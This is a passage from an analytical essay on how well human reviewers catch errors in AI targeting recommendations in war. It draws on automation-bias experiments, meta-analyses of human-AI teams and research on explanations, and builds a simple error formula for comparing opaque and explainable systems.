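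Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the reports of review within seconds are probably incorrect, citing the Post's investigation. The Post's figures are evidence against a general 20-second rule, but its sources also describe strikes with hardly any check. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge such claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

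The Post also reported that analysts could double-click on a prediction to see the information behind it. Frequent changes of address could raise a person's score. An analyst who saw this might have remembered that the war was forcing people to move, and looked for better evidence. Senior commanders had less chance to do so, because their reports did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. Lavender's users could apparently get some explanation, but some of them reportedly skipped the review in which they would have read it.

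### Spotting aircraft with an unreliable adviser

Accidents and leaks mostly reveal errors that reviewers missed, so they can't show what share of errors reviewers catch. Researchers can measure that share only in experiments where they know the right answers.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds for each round. They gave an answer, usually received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

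People who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after receiving its advice. The rate was 25% among those with some background and 16% among those with the most. People with a little knowledge of AI therefore seem easiest to sway. But half the advice was correct, so changing an answer was often right.

The participants also did barely better than chance at the task. They got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would have produced about 2.5. People with so little skill at a task can't be expected to catch a machine's mistakes at it.

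Kahn and her co-authors gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 8.3% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 18.2% for the comparison group. Both figures are adjusted for differences between participants, including age, sex and practice scores.

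Those rates leave out people who had already made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its advice. The cadets were right in 77% of their practice rounds and the public in 52%. If each group did as well in the easier test rounds, about 23% of the cadets' answers were wrong before they saw the AI's advice and another 8% became wrong afterward, so the cadets caught roughly 69% of the AI's errors. The same calculation gives about 34% for the public. Both estimates are probably too high because the practice rounds had no time limit.

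Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this probably overstates how often they did so. They say the figure comes from trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, yet their total of 516 trials for the cadets is close to the number of easier rounds with any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9, or about 524). Many of the cadets counted as rejecting correct advice may already have been right.

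Rejecting a system's correct output can be disastrous. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified the Iranian airliner that the ship shot down in 1988, but the crew overruled it.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the AI adviser had undergone extensive testing as when they read that testing was still under way. The comparable members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' attention to this evidence is encouraging, but they were students earning a little course credit, not officers near the end of a long shift. The AI was also wrong half the time, far more often than any system an army would knowingly field. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people make more errors of this kind with automation that is consistently very accurate, so improving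 a classifier may make its reviewers worse at catching its mistakes.

### When the machine is better than the reviewer

There is much more civilian evidence. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments, comparing each human-AI team with whichever of the two did better alone. It measured the difference as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. On average the teams did worse, with a g of −0.23. They did better than the people or the AI alone when the people were the more accurate of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was.

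Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published a follow-up on generative AI, which produces text and images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). They update it automatically, and it covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI teams outperformed people working alone (g = 0.53). But in the 171 results that allowed the comparison, teams again did worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35).

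These averages come from very different tasks with widely varying results, so they don't predict how a targeting cell will perform. But they seriously weaken the assumption that adding a person to an accurate system can only make it safer. If the software is more accurate than its reviewers, the reviewers will on average introduce more errors than they correct, unless they have information the software lacks.

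Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. In targeting, software might search for vehicles while an analyst finds out who lives nearby. The analyst would then add new information instead of a second opinion on the same photograph.

### What explanations change

Nobody in the aircraft experiments received an explanation. The cadets caught errors by comparing the picture with the guide. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations directly, using three datasets and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People who received the AI's advice made better decisions than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not improve decisions further, but it made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was right.

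This finding weakens the case for explainability, because a reviewer who accepts more recommendations, whether right or wrong, catches fewer errors. Bansal and colleagues also point out that earlier studies found that explanations helped only where the AI alone did better than both the person alone and the two together. In that situation, people would do best to accept every recommendation, so anything that makes them more compliant will look like an improvement.

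Other results suggest that explanations help. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, AI improved people's performance over working unaided by more when it gave explanations than when it didn't (p = 0.002). But the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways, and the researchers treat the link as a hypothesis to test. Participants in DARPA's programme found explanations more useful when the AI was wrong, the opposite of what Bansal's result suggests.

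The kind of explanation may account for some of the disagreement. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs make people engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. The message "Launch tube detected" gives a reviewer a reason to agree, but she could check the identification herself if the system showed a close-up of the supposed tube next to pictures of drainpipes and rolled tarpaulins.

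### A formula for accuracy and review together

Suppose a system recommends targets and a person reviews every one. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and h the share of correct recommendations that she wrongly overturns. The error rate of the system and the reviewer together is

team error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)h

The first term is the errors she misses and the second is the errors she adds. With illustrative values for an opaque and an explainable model:

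| | e | c | h | Team error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opaque | 3% | 10% | 0.5% | 3.2% |
| Explainable | 5% | 50% | 0.5% | 3.0% |

Out of 1,000 recommendations, the opaque model gets 30 wrong. Its reviewers catch 3 of those but also overturn about 5 good recommendations, leaving about 32 errors. The explainable model is less accurate and gets 50 wrong, but its reviewers catch 25 and overturn about 5 good ones, leaving slightly fewer errors, about 30.

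It stays ahead only while its reviewers catch enough errors. Setting the two team errors equal gives a value for c of about 46%, and below that the opaque model wins. The required share depends heavily on how much accuracy the army gives up. If everything about the opaque system stays the same and h is 0.5% for both:

| Explainable model's own error rate | Share of its errors that reviewers must catch |
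| --- | --- |
| 3.5% | 23% |
| 4% | 32% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 6.5% | 58% |

If the explainable model is only slightly less accurate, as in the better results on birds and cars, its reviewers need to catch only a few extra errors to make up the difference.

The result is also very sensitive to h, because h applies to correct recommendations, which are the great majority. If seeing reasons led reviewers to overturn 1% of correct recommendations instead of 0.5%, the explainable model's team error would rise to about 3.5% and its advantage would disappear.

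Review lowers the total number of errors only if ec is greater than (1 − e)h. The opaque system in the example does not meet this condition, because its reviewers prevent 3 mistaken strikes but block about 5 lawful ones. Without review, its error rate would fall from 3.2% to 3.0%, about the same as the explainable system's.

An army might still want them, because the two kinds of error are not equally bad. Approving a mistaken recommendation can kill civilians, while reviewers can often take a second look at a launcher they wrongly rejected, though it may fire in the meantime. If one mistaken strike is as bad as two missed launchers, preventing 3 mistaken strikes is worth missing 5 launchers. So it makes sense to report the two terms separately as well as their sum.

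Suppose that, in line with Bansal's finding, adding explanations to a model with 5% error makes reviewers more trusting. The share of its errors they catch (c) falls from 30% to 20%, and the share of its correct recommendations they reject (h) falls from 2% to 1%. Team error falls from 5.4% to about 5.0%, so a ministry that looked only at the total would conclude that the explanations had worked. But out of 1,000 recommendations, 40 mistaken strikes would go ahead instead of 35.

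### Whether reviewers can catch half the errors

The cadets' rough figure of 69% suggests that trained people can catch more than half of a system's errors under good conditions. The cadets had a picture, a guide to what to look for, and an adviser that was wrong often enough to justify doubting it. With real software that was wrong 5% of the time, they would probably have caught a smaller share of the errors.

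The cadets also did this without explanations, and would presumably do the same for an opaque model whose targets they could see. If reviewers catch half of the opaque model's errors too, its team error falls to 2.0%, and reviewers of the explainable model would have to catch about 70% of its errors to match that. Nearly all of the explainable model's advantage in the original example comes from the assumption that explanations raise the share of errors caught from 10% to 50%.

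None of these experiments shows explanations having an effect that large, and in Bansal's they had no such benefit. The closest is the test with wolves and huskies, in which explanations led far more students to suspect that the model was relying on snow. But those students were judging a model at leisure, as a developer would, rather than deciding whether to accept a single output.

For rocket launchers, then, the experiments don't support choosing a model with a 5% error rate over one with a 3% error rate on the grounds that its explanations will help reviewers. A reviewer can look at the vehicle herself, and a clear photograph may help her more than an explanation of the software's reasoning. The choice is much closer if the error rates differ by half a percentage point.

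When software selects a house from phone records, by contrast, the reviewer may have nothing to check unless she can see the evidence behind the recommendation. Reviewers of an opaque system might really catch only 10% of its errors, while those who could follow up the evidence might catch many more. This is an inference from what a reviewer could know, not a measured result. The most useful experiment would give intelligence analysts files on houses, some with the supporting evidence and some with only a score, and count both kinds of error.

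### Interfaces that might help

One way to reduce automation bias is to have the reviewer judge first. She looks at the vehicle and records an answer before seeing the software's recommendation, so it can't influence her first impression. Because the aircraft experiments used this order for everyone, they can't show how much it helped. Judging first also means doing the whole job twice, which loses much of the time the software saves. And people may stick to a wrong first answer, just as participants judging hotel reviews mostly kept their own judgements when better software disagreed.

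Requiring separate sources is a stricter version of the same idea. If each human source independently exposed half of the false predictions, two together would expose 75%. Going from two sources to one, as the Israeli army reportedly did, would then double the share of false predictions that got through, from 25% to 50%. A second source helps less if both repeat the same rumour.

A system can also report its uncertainty or give no answer. Suppose the opaque model refers the 100 least certain of its 1,000 recommendations to a human reviewer, and these include 20 of its 30 errors. With a tenth as many cases to review, she has ten times as long for each. If she catches 60% of the errors in those 100 cases and overturns 5% of the correct recommendations, she misses 8 errors and adds 4. With the 10 errors that the model didn't refer, the total is 22, or 2.2%, which is lower than for either system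 in the first example.

That calculation holds only if the software is less confident about the targets it gets wrong. An outdated database label, like the one for the school in Minab, doesn't lower a system's confidence, and a strike based on it would go ahead among the 900 that nobody had looked at closely. The scheme therefore suits low-stakes sorting better than approving strikes. For strikes, an army could use the same score to decide which targets get an hour of review and which get ten minutes.

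The Patriot case suggests a simpler improvement, which is to make the controls clearer. In automatic mode, making a launcher ready could also fire it, and the officer either didn't know about that mode or forgot it. A separate command to fire, or a plain warning that the battery was in automatic mode, might have saved the F/A-18. UNIDIR warns that adding displays to explain an AI system can weaken control by complicating the interface. An army should probably fix the controls before adding explanations.

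Reviewers also need time, though perhaps less than armies suppose. At 20 seconds each, reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours. At an hour each, it takes 37,000 hours, or about 15 eight-hour days for 300 analysts, roughly the number of soldiers who staffed the Israeli target centre early in the war, according to the Post. They had other targets to vet as well, and some names would need much longer. Still, a proper check seems worth a delay of a few weeks when the people named are not about to attack anyone. Patriot crews can't wait that long, so Hawley recommends long practice on difficult cases to teach them when to trust the system and when to question it. After 2003 the army began to teach crews how to query the system's classifications, but he found that the training was still too short and that crews changed jobs before they became really proficient.

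An army can measure c and h by running an exercise with planted errors, like the one with civilian sites under outdated labels, provided that it also counts the good targets its staff reject. With 100 planted errors, a measured catch rate of 50% could be off by about 10 percentage points either way. Distinguishing a catch rate of 50% from the 46% that the explainable model needs would take about 600 planted errors. These would also have to be rare among the genuine targets, since staff who expect every second target to be false will check more carefully than they do in a war.
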